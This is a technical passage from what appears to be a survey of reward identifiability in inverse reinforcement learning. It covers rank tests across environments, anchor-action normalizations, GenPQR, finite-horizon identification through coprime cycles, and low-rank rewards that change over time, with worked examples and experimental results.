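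When transition probabilities are estimated, random errors also usually make dependent equations look independent, so the estimated matrix may have rank 2n − 1 even if the true one doesn't. For example, if a driver happened to see slightly more rain on the highway than in town, the estimated probability of rain would depend on the driver's route, even though the route doesn't affect the weather.

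Rolland and colleagues derive a safer test. Suppose that every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, measured by the largest singular value of the difference. The true environments then pass the rank test if the σ of the estimated matrix satisfies

σ > ε √(2k) max(γ₁, γ₂).

With five actions and discount factors of at most 0.9, a σ above about 2.8ε is enough to establish that exact policies would identify the reward. The recovered reward may still be inaccurate if σ is small and the policies contain errors. The number of samples needed to reach a given ε grows like 1/ε².

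When two environments share a discount factor, the second principal angle used by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour plays a similar role to σ. The error in estimating its sine is at most proportional to the error in the transition matrices.

### Tests in simulated environments

Rolland and colleagues checked their conditions in four kinds of simulated environment, using the experts' optimal policies rather than recorded behavior. Their experiments therefore test the algebra and show how often the rank condition holds, but they don't measure how much data an observer needs.

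The rank condition held in environments without special structure. With random transition matrices for n = 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was 35, the required 2n − 1, for all 100 random seeds. Cao and colleagues' experiment with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25 also used random transitions.

One experiment used a grid world with 100 cells and four directions of movement. With probability α, the agent moves to a random neighboring cell instead of the intended one. The reward depends on the cell and includes a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left. Two experts with the same discount factor, γ = 0.9, but different values of α, 0.4 and 0.2, were enough to recover this reward up to a constant. Two experts with the same α and different discount factors were also enough.

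Adding wind to the grid made identification impossible. The wind pushes the agent one extra step. Its direction is part of the state, which increases the number of states to 400, but it is an exogenous variable because it doesn't depend on the agent. Adding experts who faced different distributions of wind directions reduced the ambiguity, but experts beyond the fourth reduced it no further. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of experts that help is linked to the number of wind directions.

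Another test used a standard model of corporate investment, in which a firm chooses how much to invest given its capital and an exogenous level of productivity. With 20 levels of each, there are 400 states. Two firms that faced productivity shocks of different sizes gave a rank of 552, far below the required 799. The exogenous variable accounts for only 20 of the 248 free directions, including the constant. Much of the rest probably arises because the two environments are so similar. Capital responds to investment in exactly the same way in both.

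### When two environments are enough for a third

Even if two experts' policies don't identify the reward, they may be enough to predict behavior in a particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues say that two environments *generalize* to a third if every reward that explains both experts' policies leads to the true optimal policy there. This happens if and only if every shaping term common to the first two environments is also a shaping term in the third, in which case observing an expert in the third environment would reveal nothing new about the reward.

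This condition can also be checked by comparing the ranks of two matrices. The two environments generalize to the third if and only if the matrix for all three environments, which has 3n columns, has rank exactly n greater than the matrix for the first two.

The test explains why, once the observer in the wind experiment had seen four experts, any reward that fit their policies also gave the optimal policy under new wind distributions, even though the true reward was not identified. The observer still could not tell how much the agent liked different winds, but that does not affect any policy in the grid. The investment model also passed the test for a third environment, where shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6, compared with 0.02 and 0.04 for the two observed firms.

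A reward inferred from two experts who act in the same environment with different discount factors doesn't always generalize to a third discount factor. Rolland and colleagues prove that it does if some action's transition matrix commutes with those of all the other actions, meaning that taking that action before or after any other leads to the same distribution over states. On an endless grid, for example, going north and then east leads to the same place as going east and then north. The edges of a finite grid break this condition, but the inferred rewards still generalized in their experiments. In the three-state example above, the condition fails and the reward doesn't generalize.

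### Choosing the environments

So far, the observer has had to accept the agents' environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose them. Their agent is an exact maximizer, and its reward depends only on the state. They distinguish *representational* unidentifiability, which includes the unknown scale and constant and which no experiment can remove, from *experimental* unidentifiability, which arises when the agent's behavior in a particular environment is consistent with two different rewards. If the observer can impose any transition probabilities, a small, logarithmic number of environments removes the experimental part. If only certain environments are available, repeatedly choosing the one expected to be most informative is close to optimal.

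*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) also lets the observer add a known reward to the agent's own. One reference state has reward zero, and the agent can't leave it. In every other state, the agent can either stay or move to the reference state. If it stays in state s, its own reward for s plus the added reward must be at least zero, and if it leaves, the sum must be at most zero. The observer then changes the added reward and repeats the experiment, each time halving the range of possible values for the agent's own reward in s.

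The search runs in all states at once, so the number of tasks doesn't grow with the number of states. If the agent's rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten tasks determine each one to within 0.001. Because the added rewards have known sizes, the search also determines the scale of the agent's rewards, which an exact maximizer's behavior normally leaves unknown.

An observer of an entropy-regularized agent needs no such search, because two suitable environments are enough if the observer knows the policies and λ exactly. Cao and colleagues contrast this with the two earlier papers.

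Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that must act on a person's behalf in tasks it cannot choose. The learner maintains an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts optimally for the reward at its center. When the learner's policy falls short by more than ε, the person demonstrates the right behavior, and the learner discards the half of the ellipsoid that contradicts the demonstration. With d unknown reward values, the learner makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes, however the tasks are chosen. It may never identify the reward, since it can copy the first demonstration if every task is the same.

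With real demonstrations, the choice of environments affects how much data the observer needs. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for entropy-regularized experts. Its algorithm first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then estimates how strongly the optimal policy in each environment responds to changes in the reward, and requests the next demonstration in the environment expected to add the most information beyond what earlier demonstrations provided.

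After the initial phase, the worst shortfall in any of the available environments provably falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on the number of reward directions that the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments. A new environment adds error from reward directions that none of the available environments reveal, and more demonstrations in the available environments can't reduce this error.

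In one experiment, the observer could choose from 100 mazes with the same goals but different walls. Choosing mazes actively from the start worked as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through them did with 100. The version that the theorems cover, which has an initial phase, took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the fully active one. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wanders at random, so the observer learns that all the cells the expert can reach have the same reward.

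Active choice helped less in other cases. All methods performed about equally well when every environment revealed the same information. When the environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, the algorithm chose them about equally often, much like cycling through them. Villin and colleagues tested only small environments with exactly optimal simulated experts. They expect their approach to be useful when the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to collect, as in a robotics lab that can vary the mass or friction of objects.

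### Finding two suitable agents

Outside the laboratory, the observer needs two agents with the same reward and a known difference in their circumstances. Rolland and colleagues argue that differences in environments are common. Engineers already train controllers for robots with different masses and friction coefficients, and a single person may adapt to a changing economy. For the equations to describe a single reward, the agent must have fully adapted to each environment, and the reward r(s,a) must stay the same, unlike the taxi driver's reward at the airport.

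A second discount factor avoids this problem because the transition probabilities stay the same, but two agents with known, different discount factors are much harder to find. Rolland and colleagues defend their assumptions only for varying environments. People who differ in patience may well differ in tastes too, and the analyst rarely knows their discount factors. Firms are a better case if the analyst can calculate discount factors from the interest rates the firms pay and is willing to assume they value profits the same way.

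An experimenter can also create a difference in discount factors by ending a task at random. If the task continues after each step with probability 0.6, whatever the agent does, the agent's effective discount factor is 0.6 times the original. The experimenter then knows the ratio of the two discount factors, but not their values.

Yao and colleagues found that a wrong reward can explain every observed policy if the observer is mistaken about the discount factors. Suppose the second agent in the two-state example has γ = 0.7, so it heads for B about 70% of the time, but the observer believes it has γ = 0.5. The equations then give a reward of 0.61 for being in B and 0.55 for heading there, instead of 1.22 and 0. This reward explains both policies exactly at the assumed discount factors, and the leftover equation holds, so the observer cannot detect the mistake from the data.

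## Restrictions on the reward that make one policy enough

An observer who sees only one agent in one environment must get the missing information from assumptions about the reward. The policy leaves one number free for each of the n states, so the observer needs n more equations, or n − 1 if the overall constant can stay unknown.

The number of equations in an assumption also affects whether the observer can test it against behavior. If the assumption supplies exactly the n missing equations, one reward usually satisfies it whatever the policy is, so the observer cannot discover that it is wrong. If it supplies more than n, no reward satisfies it for most policies, so behavior can contradict it.

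### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose that the observer assumes a reward r(s) that is the same for every action. Applying the formula from Theorem 1 to an action a and a fixed reference action a₀, and setting the two rewards equal, gives

λ log( π(a|s)/π(a₀|s) ) = γ ( E[v(s') | s,a] − E[v(s') | s,a₀] ) for every state s and action a.

The immediate rewards cancel, so any preference between actions must come from the states they lead to. By Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues, a state-only reward can explain the policy if and only if some function v solves all of these equations.

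Most policies fail this test. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 400 equations but only 99 unknown differences between the values v(s), so the policy must satisfy at least 301 conditions. In the two-state example, suppose the agent headed for B 75% of the time from A but 60% from B. The equation for A would give v(B) − v(A) = 1.22 and the equation for B would give 0.45, so no state-only reward could explain the behavior.

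Wrong transition probabilities could cause this failure, and so could an agent whose randomness doesn't follow the softmax rule. A wrong λ or γ can't, because as long as both are positive, changing either one only rescales v and doesn't affect whether the equations have a solution.

When the equations have no solution, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution for v. In a sense, this makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible. For the agent that heads for B 75% and 60% of the time, it gives a reward under which, in both states, moving is worth 0.35 more than staying. The agent therefore appears to prefer B and also to enjoy moving slightly.

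Passing the test doesn't show that the assumption is true, because the log-policy reward, which depends on the action, always explains the same policy.

If a solution exists, it is unique up to a constant exactly when only constant functions of the state have the same expected value at the next step under every action (Cao and colleagues, Corollary 3). The same condition applies to two discount factors in a single environment. When it holds, the policy determines v up to a constant c, which changes the reward by (1 − γ)c everywhere. The gambler's environment with the fair bet fails this condition, so the reward remains ambiguous even if the observer is sure that it depends only on wealth.

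### Decomposability

Fu, Luo and Levine, who proposed adversarial IRL, gave a similar condition in 2018 and called environments that satisfy it "decomposable". According to Cao and colleagues, that condition is imprecise about the role of the choice of actions, and on some readings it is not sufficient. In the corrected version, two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, possibly using different actions. If x is linked to y and y to z, then x is also linked to z. An environment is *reward-decomposable* if all of its states are linked.

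In a deterministic environment, if one action leads from a state to x and another leads from the same state to y, a function with the same next value under both actions must have equal values at x and y. If such links connect all the states, the function must be constant everywhere, as Corollary 3 requires.

A worker chooses between two offices each morning and then always returns home. This environment fails the condition because home isn't linked to either office, although the offices are linked to each other, since the worker can reach both from home. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward for being at home and subtracting 1 from the reward for being at either office leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because each morning's gain cancels the discounted loss that follows it. An observer can therefore learn which office the worker prefers but not whether the worker likes being at work.

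With random transitions, linking all the states is not enough to identify the reward. The comfortable gambler can reach poverty, comfort and riches in one step, so all three states are linked, but the reward is still not identified. Cao and colleagues give an even simpler example, an environment with a single action. If every transition is possible, all the states are linked, but the agent has no choices, so its policy is the same for every reward.

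Their Corollary 4 adds the missing requirement that, in each state, the number of actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities must equal the number of possible next states. In a reward-decomposable environment that meets this requirement, one optimal policy identifies a state-only reward up to a constant. The comfortable gambler fails it because there are three possible next states and only two actions. A third action, such as a bet at odds of 60 to 40, would be enough. An environment that fails the requirement may still pass the exact test in Corollary 3. With random transition matrices, for example, two actions are usually enough for any number of states.

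Kang applies the same reasoning to adversarial IRL, whose score consists of a reward part g and a potential h. Suppose the true reward and g depend only on the state, transitions are deterministic, all states are linked and training succeeds exactly. Then h equals the soft value plus a constant c, and g equals the true reward plus (1 − γ)c. Kang shows that each of these conditions matters. For example, if the agent can never return to its starting state, that state has no links, and adding any amount to its reward leaves behavior unchanged. A 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues replaces the potential of the state actually reached with an estimate of its expected value, which lets the score match the expert's policy in random environments. By Kang's analysis, this makes an exact fit possible but doesn't make the reward unique.

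### Anchor actions

Economists usually allow the reward to depend on the action and instead assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. This anchor action, written a* for state s, can differ between states, and its reward is usually set to zero. Kang recovers the reward in three steps, using a method credited to Magnac and Thesmar. For a general λ, the method works as follows.

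First, the log-probabilities give the differences between Q-values in each state:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,a*) = λ log π(a|s) − λ log π(a*|s).

Second, there are two expressions for the anchor's Q-value. The softmax rule gives V(s) + λ log π(a*|s). Since the anchor's immediate reward is zero, the Q-value also equals γE[V(s') | s,a*]. Equating them gives

V(s) = −λ log π(a*|s) + γ E[V(s') | s,a*].

This equation is linear, and V is its only unknown. It has the same form as the equation for the value of always taking the anchor when doing so gives a reward of −λ log π(a*|s). Since γ < 1, it has exactly one solution. A low probability of choosing the anchor in a state raises that state's inferred value, because the agent must have better actions available there.

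Third, V gives the anchor's Q-value, the first step gives the Q-values of the other actions, and

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s') | s,a].

If staying is the anchor in the two-state example, the second step gives V(A) = 1.39 + 0.9V(A) and V(B) = 0.29 + 0.9V(B), so V(A) = 13.86 and V(B) = 2.88. The third step then gives the last of the five rewards in the earlier swap example. Other anchors give other rewards. The last column of the following table shows the prediction from each reward if the two actions in A swap effects.

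| Action with zero reward | Other action in A | Other action in B | Heads for B from A after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staying | 10.99 | −10.99 | almost 0% |
| Moving | −0.58 | 0.58 | 53% |
| Whichever leads to B | −1.10 | −1.10 | 25% |

All three rewards explain the original policy exactly, and so would the reward from any other anchor. The assumption supplies exactly n equations, so the observer can't refute it with one policy and would need other evidence, such as a second policy from a suitable environment.

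We can calculate how much harm a wrong anchor does. Suppose that the anchor's true reward in state s is ρ(s) rather than zero, and let U(s) be the discounted total of ρ that the agent would earn by always taking the anchor from s onward. The recovered soft value is then too low by U(s), and the recovered reward is

r(s,a) − U(s) + γ E[U(s') | s,a].

If ρ is the same in every state, assuming zero for staying only shifts the reward by a constant. Otherwise, the error in the recovered reward can be much larger than ρ. If the agent's true reward is 1.22 for each step in B, assuming zero for staying is correct in A and off by 1.22 in B. But an agent that stays in B forever earns a discounted total of 12.21, so the recovered reward for moving from A to B is too high by 0.9 × 12.21 = 10.99.

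### Is the anchor only a normalization?

Kang describes the anchor assumption as "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it fixes the location of the reward without limiting which preferences the model can represent. In a review of earlier work, Gao calls the same practice "famously *not* free" in dynamic discrete choice. Gao doesn't analyze that model, but applying the paper's definitions to it shows that each statement is right about something different.

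Gao treats two versions of a model as equivalent if one can be transformed into the other without changing the data or violating any of the model's assumptions. A normalization picks exactly one version from each equivalent group. If the observer has assumed nothing else about the reward, each group is a feasible reward set, and the three steps above pick exactly one reward from it. The anchor is therefore a normalization by Gao's definition, as Kang claims.

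By Gao's theorem, however, a normalization can't identify anything new. If setting the anchor's reward to zero is a convention, then the recovered reward is an arbitrary choice from the feasible set, and its predictions for a changed environment depend on that choice. The table shows three such predictions. Kang's theorem that the anchor identifies the reward is correct only if the anchor's reward really is zero or some other known amount. That assumption is a substantive claim about the agent rather than a convention, because it rules out most of the rewards that fit the policy.

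The idea that the anchor is harmless probably comes from models in which people choose only once. Gao shows that in a standard model of consumer demand, setting the utility of buying nothing to zero doesn't affect market shares or price elasticities. In the simplest logit version, it doesn't affect changes in consumer surplus measured in dollars either. A one-time choice has no later states, so the anchor only shifts the utility of every option by the same amount. When choices affect later states, changing the baseline in each state changes the rewards of actions by different amounts, depending on where they lead.

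Whether a restriction is a normalization also depends on the other assumptions. If the observer assumes that the reward depends only on the state, setting an anchor action's reward to zero makes every reward zero, which can explain only an agent that acts uniformly at random. Gao describes a similar problem in models of skill formation, where economists fix the scale of a person's unobserved skill in every period. Fixing the scale is harmless if the model of how skills develop is flexible enough, but some common formulas already determine how the scale changes between periods.

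An analyst who wants to predict behavior in a new environment needs a reason to believe that the anchor's reward is the same in every state. The assumption may be reasonable for a firm that stays out of a market and earns nothing. It is much less reasonable for a doctor who gives no treatment, because the consequences of waiting depend on how sick the patient is.

### Recovering the reward with classification and regression

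The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), called GenPQR, generalizes the anchor in the same way as the transfer method of Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, by fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each state:

Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s).

The analyst chooses the weights μ, which sum to 1 in each state, and the target g. Equal weights and g = 0 set the average reward in each state to zero. In the two-state example, this gives the log-policy reward plus 0.84.

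With λ = 1, the method adds a shaping term c(s) − γE[c(s') | s,a] to the log-policy reward, with c chosen so that the sum's average under the weights μ is g(s) in each state. This condition is a linear equation for c, and its solution is minus the value of following μ as a policy with reward log π(a|s) − g(s). Finding the normalized reward therefore reduces to evaluating a known policy, for which reinforcement learning has many algorithms.

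In practice, the analyst first trains a classifier to predict the agent's action from the state, which gives an estimate of log π. In the second stage, the analyst repeatedly fits a regression to estimate a function Q(s,a). The target for each recorded transition is

log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ μ(b|s') Q(s',b), with the sum over all actions b,

where Q comes from the previous regression. The reward is Q(s,a), minus its μ-weighted average in state s, plus g(s). Because the regressions use the recorded next states directly, the analyst doesn't need to estimate the transition probabilities separately. One older approach in economics does need them: it estimates the transition probabilities and then simulates long sequences in which the agent always takes the anchor action. As Kang points out, errors in the estimated probabilities accumulate over those sequences.

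The normalization also affects how much data the analyst needs. The error bound for GenPQR grows with the square root of the largest ratio μ(a|s)/π(a|s). If the agent takes the anchor 1% of the time in some state, the largest ratio is at least 100 and its square root is at least 10. Spreading the weight over actions the agent takes frequently keeps the ratio small.

The experiments compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, a 2020 method by Sinong Geng and colleagues that learns one of its functions only from transitions in which the agent took the anchor action. With 200 recorded trajectories and a rare anchor, the mean squared error of the recovered reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, it was 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. When the number of actions rose to 40, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. The anchor's true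 reward is zero in this simulator, so the experiments test each method only with a correct normalization.

A further experiment estimated g from data instead of setting it by convention. It used a second data set that recorded states and noisy rewards, but not actions, for agents that followed the same policy. The average recorded reward in each state estimates the average reward under that policy, so the analyst can set μ = π and estimate g from the data. With 5,000 of these trajectories, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with the anchor. A hospital might have such data if it recorded patients' outcomes without their treatments, but the outcomes would have to measure the reward that doctors pursue, in units that match the assumed λ.

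### A constant reward and a final decision

An agent with a deadline changes its policy as the deadline approaches, even if its reward stays the same. Suppose the two-state agent makes two decisions, receives a reward of 1.22 for each step in B, and receives nothing afterward. Its first decision affects where it spends the second step, so it heads for B 75% of the time. Its second decision can't affect what it receives, so it picks each action half the time.

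An observer who knows that nothing follows the last decision can infer the immediate rewards from that decision. The agent splits evenly between staying and moving there, so both must have the same immediate reward in each state. Any preference in the first decision must then come from future value, so B must be worth (log 3)/0.9 = 1.22 more than A. Under the log-policy reward, the agent would have headed for B 75% of the time in both decisions. Under the reward with v = (0, 10), it would almost never have headed for B in the last decision.

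Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for deterministic environments with a single starting state. In this setting, Ziebart's trajectory model is correct for an agent with λ = 1, so the observer can learn the total reward of every complete sequence of states and actions up to a common constant. Kim and colleagues call this weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means that these totals also determine the reward of each state and action up to a constant.

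Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random transitions and to any known terminal reward z(s), which the agent receives after its last decision. Write v(s) for the soft value just before that decision, at time T − 1. Then

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[z(s') | s,a],

where π is the policy for the last decision and only v is unknown. The same reward must also explain every earlier policy. Substituting it into the equations for earlier decisions, one step at a time, gives an expression for the soft value of the starting state under any fixed plan of actions:

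V₀(s₀) = Σ D(s) v(s) + a known number, with the sum over all states s.

D(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s under the plan. The left-hand side is the same for every plan, so each pair of plans gives an equation for v.

Cao and colleagues prove that the policies determine the reward up to a constant if the agent can be in any state at its last decision and the plans have n linearly independent lists of visits. If only the first condition holds, the reward stays ambiguous. In the two-state example, staying in A for both decisions gives 1.9 discounted visits to A and none to B, while moving to B at the first decision gives 1 to A and 0.9 to B. These two lists are linearly independent, so two decisions are enough.

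The observer can test whether the reward stays the same over time. In the two-state example, two decisions give four independent probabilities, but a reward that stays the same has only three unknowns, apart from a constant added to every reward. The probabilities must therefore satisfy one condition, that the log-odds of heading for B change by the same amount between decisions in both states. Longer horizons add more conditions.

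The result depends heavily on observing the last decision and knowing the terminal reward. With the true reward in the example, the agent heads for B 75% of the time in every decision except the last, however many there are. An observer who misses the last decision sees a policy that never changes and learns no more than from an endless record. Assuming the wrong terminal reward causes a similar problem. If the agent also values ending in B at 1.22 more than ending in A, it heads for B 75% of the time in the last decision too. An observer who assumes that the terminal reward is zero will then infer the log-policy reward, which fits all the observed behavior.

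### Why cycles of coprime length matter

In the earlier example, the worker alternates between home and one of two offices, so the starting location determines which steps are spent at home. Every plan from the same start therefore includes the same discounted number of visits to home, and comparing plans can't show how much being at home is worth, even with a deadline.

Every cycle in this environment has an even length. The same difficulty arises whenever all cycle lengths share a divisor greater than 1. The states then fall into groups that the agent visits in a fixed rotation, so it can't replace a visit to one group with a visit to another.

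Two cycles of coprime length, meaning that only 1 divides both lengths, break the rotation. Cao and colleagues give an example with three states in which A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. One cycle, from A to B and back, has two steps. The other goes through C and has three. Over seven decisions, the agent can visit A, B and C

- 3, 2 and 2 times,
- 3, 3 and 1 times, or
- 4, 3 and 0 times.

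These lists are linearly independent, so without discounting they determine v up to a constant. In general, if the cycles through the starting state have coprime lengths R and R', the agent can combine them to fill any sufficiently long stretch of time and then go to any state. In a deterministic environment where the agent can reach every state in at most d steps, a horizon of d + RR' decisions is enough. In the example, this horizon is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 decisions.

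An action that leaves the agent where it is counts as a cycle of length 1, which is coprime to every other length. If the starting state has such an action, d + 1 decisions are enough. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer a mouse's preferences to design the maze so that the mouse can stay put. The mouse must also know when the trial will end, since otherwise its behavior wouldn't change as the end approached.

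Kim and colleagues represent the environment as a graph whose nodes are state-action pairs. If the agent can get from any node to any other and the observer can learn total rewards, then the reward is strongly identifiable for some horizon exactly when no integer greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. An existing algorithm can check the cycle condition in time proportional to the number of edges.

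Random transitions can still make the reward unidentifiable. In a counterexample by Kim and colleagues, every action leads to a state chosen uniformly at random. Even if the reward is 10 higher in one state than in the others, the agent can't affect how often it reaches that state, so it acts uniformly at random, as it would if every state had the same reward. Kim and colleagues left the random case open. Cao and colleagues prove that the deterministic results, including the sufficient horizons, carry over if each state has as many linearly independent actions as possible next states. They require the same condition for state-only rewards.

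### Linear features

If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the policy determines the weights as long as no combination of the features, except the one with all weights zero, is a shaping term. An analyst can check this by making the features and the n basic shaping terms the columns of a matrix and testing whether its rank is d + n.

The earlier example has one feature for being in B and another for heading there. It fails this check because the first feature minus 0.9 times the second is the shaping term with potential 1 in B and 0 in A.

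State-only rewards and anchors are both special cases of rewards built from features. A state-only reward has n features, one per state, which sum to a constant, so the policy can determine the reward only up to a constant. An anchor leaves n(k − 1) features, one for each remaining state and action. Together with the n shaping terms, these span all possible rewards, so every policy is consistent with the anchor. Using fewer features makes the assumption easier to test. With 100 states, 5 actions and 10 features that pass the rank check, there are 500 equations for 110 unknowns, so the policy must satisfy 390 further conditions if the assumption holds.

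*Learning true objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) uses linear algebra to characterize several kinds of identifiability for entropy-regularized agents with a finite horizon. It includes prior knowledge, such as known features, that can make more problems identifiable, and demonstrates the results in a grid world.

### Few changes and few features

If the reward may change over time, a deadline no longer provides the extra equations needed to identify it. The 2025 follow-up by Shehab and colleagues replaces the assumption of a constant reward with the weaker one that the reward changes as few times as possible. This weaker assumption doesn't guarantee a unique reward.

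If the times of the changes are known, the finite-horizon theorem suggests when the reward will be unique. The last stretch ends with a known terminal reward, so the policies determine its reward up to a constant if the stretch is long enough and the environment meets the two conditions. The soft value at the start of that stretch then serves as the terminal reward for the stretch before it, and the same argument repeats back to the first stretch. If a stretch is too short, its reward stays ambiguous, and the ambiguity carries over to earlier stretches.

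Behavior can't refute the assumption, because a reward that changes at every step can explain any policy. But the observer learns how many changes are needed to explain the policy, and a large number would suggest that the assumption isn't useful.

Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid of 25 cells with five actions, 50 decisions and a reward that changed five times. With the exact policy, it found all five changes at the right times. With estimated policies, it needed a great deal of data:

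| Recorded trajectories | Average number of changes found |
| --- | --- |
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

The algorithm accepts any reward that fits within the margin of error of the estimated policy. With little data, this margin is wide, so a reward with too few changes still fits. Shehab and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the method never found more changes than there were. But an analyst with a small data set could mistake a changing reward for a constant one.

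Their other assumption is that the same few features, which the analyst doesn't know in advance, explain the reward in every period. If each period's rewards form a column of a matrix, the rank of the matrix is the smallest number of features that can produce them. Most choices of the free numbers would make the columns unrelated to each other, so looking for a low rank excludes most feasible rewards. Minimizing the rank exactly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimize the sum of the matrix's singular values instead. This sum also shrinks if all the rewards are scaled down, so the method favors small rewards as well as few features.

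In a second experiment, the agent's reward was a weighted combination of two features, one for being at home and one for being at a source of water, and the weights drifted over time. The method recovered both features closely. Many pairs of features can produce the same rewards, so Shehab and colleagues aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them, which an analyst with real data couldn't do.

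They also tested whether the inferred rewards transferred to two changed grids, one with added walls and one with "sticky" cells that the agent often failed to leave. They trained a new policy on each inferred reward and measured the log-likelihood that policy assigned to the behavior of an agent with the true reward. A higher log-likelihood indicates better transfer.

| Policy | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky cells |
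| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Trained on the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Trained on a reward with smoothly drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Trained on a constant maximum-entropy reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Original policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The low-rank reward came close to the true one in both grids. The other two inferred rewards did worse than keeping the original policy in the grid with walls, and the constant reward did worse than the original policy in both grids. The true reward in this experiment consisted of two features, so the comparison favors a method that looks for a few features. For real agents, an analyst would need some other reason to expect such a simple reward.
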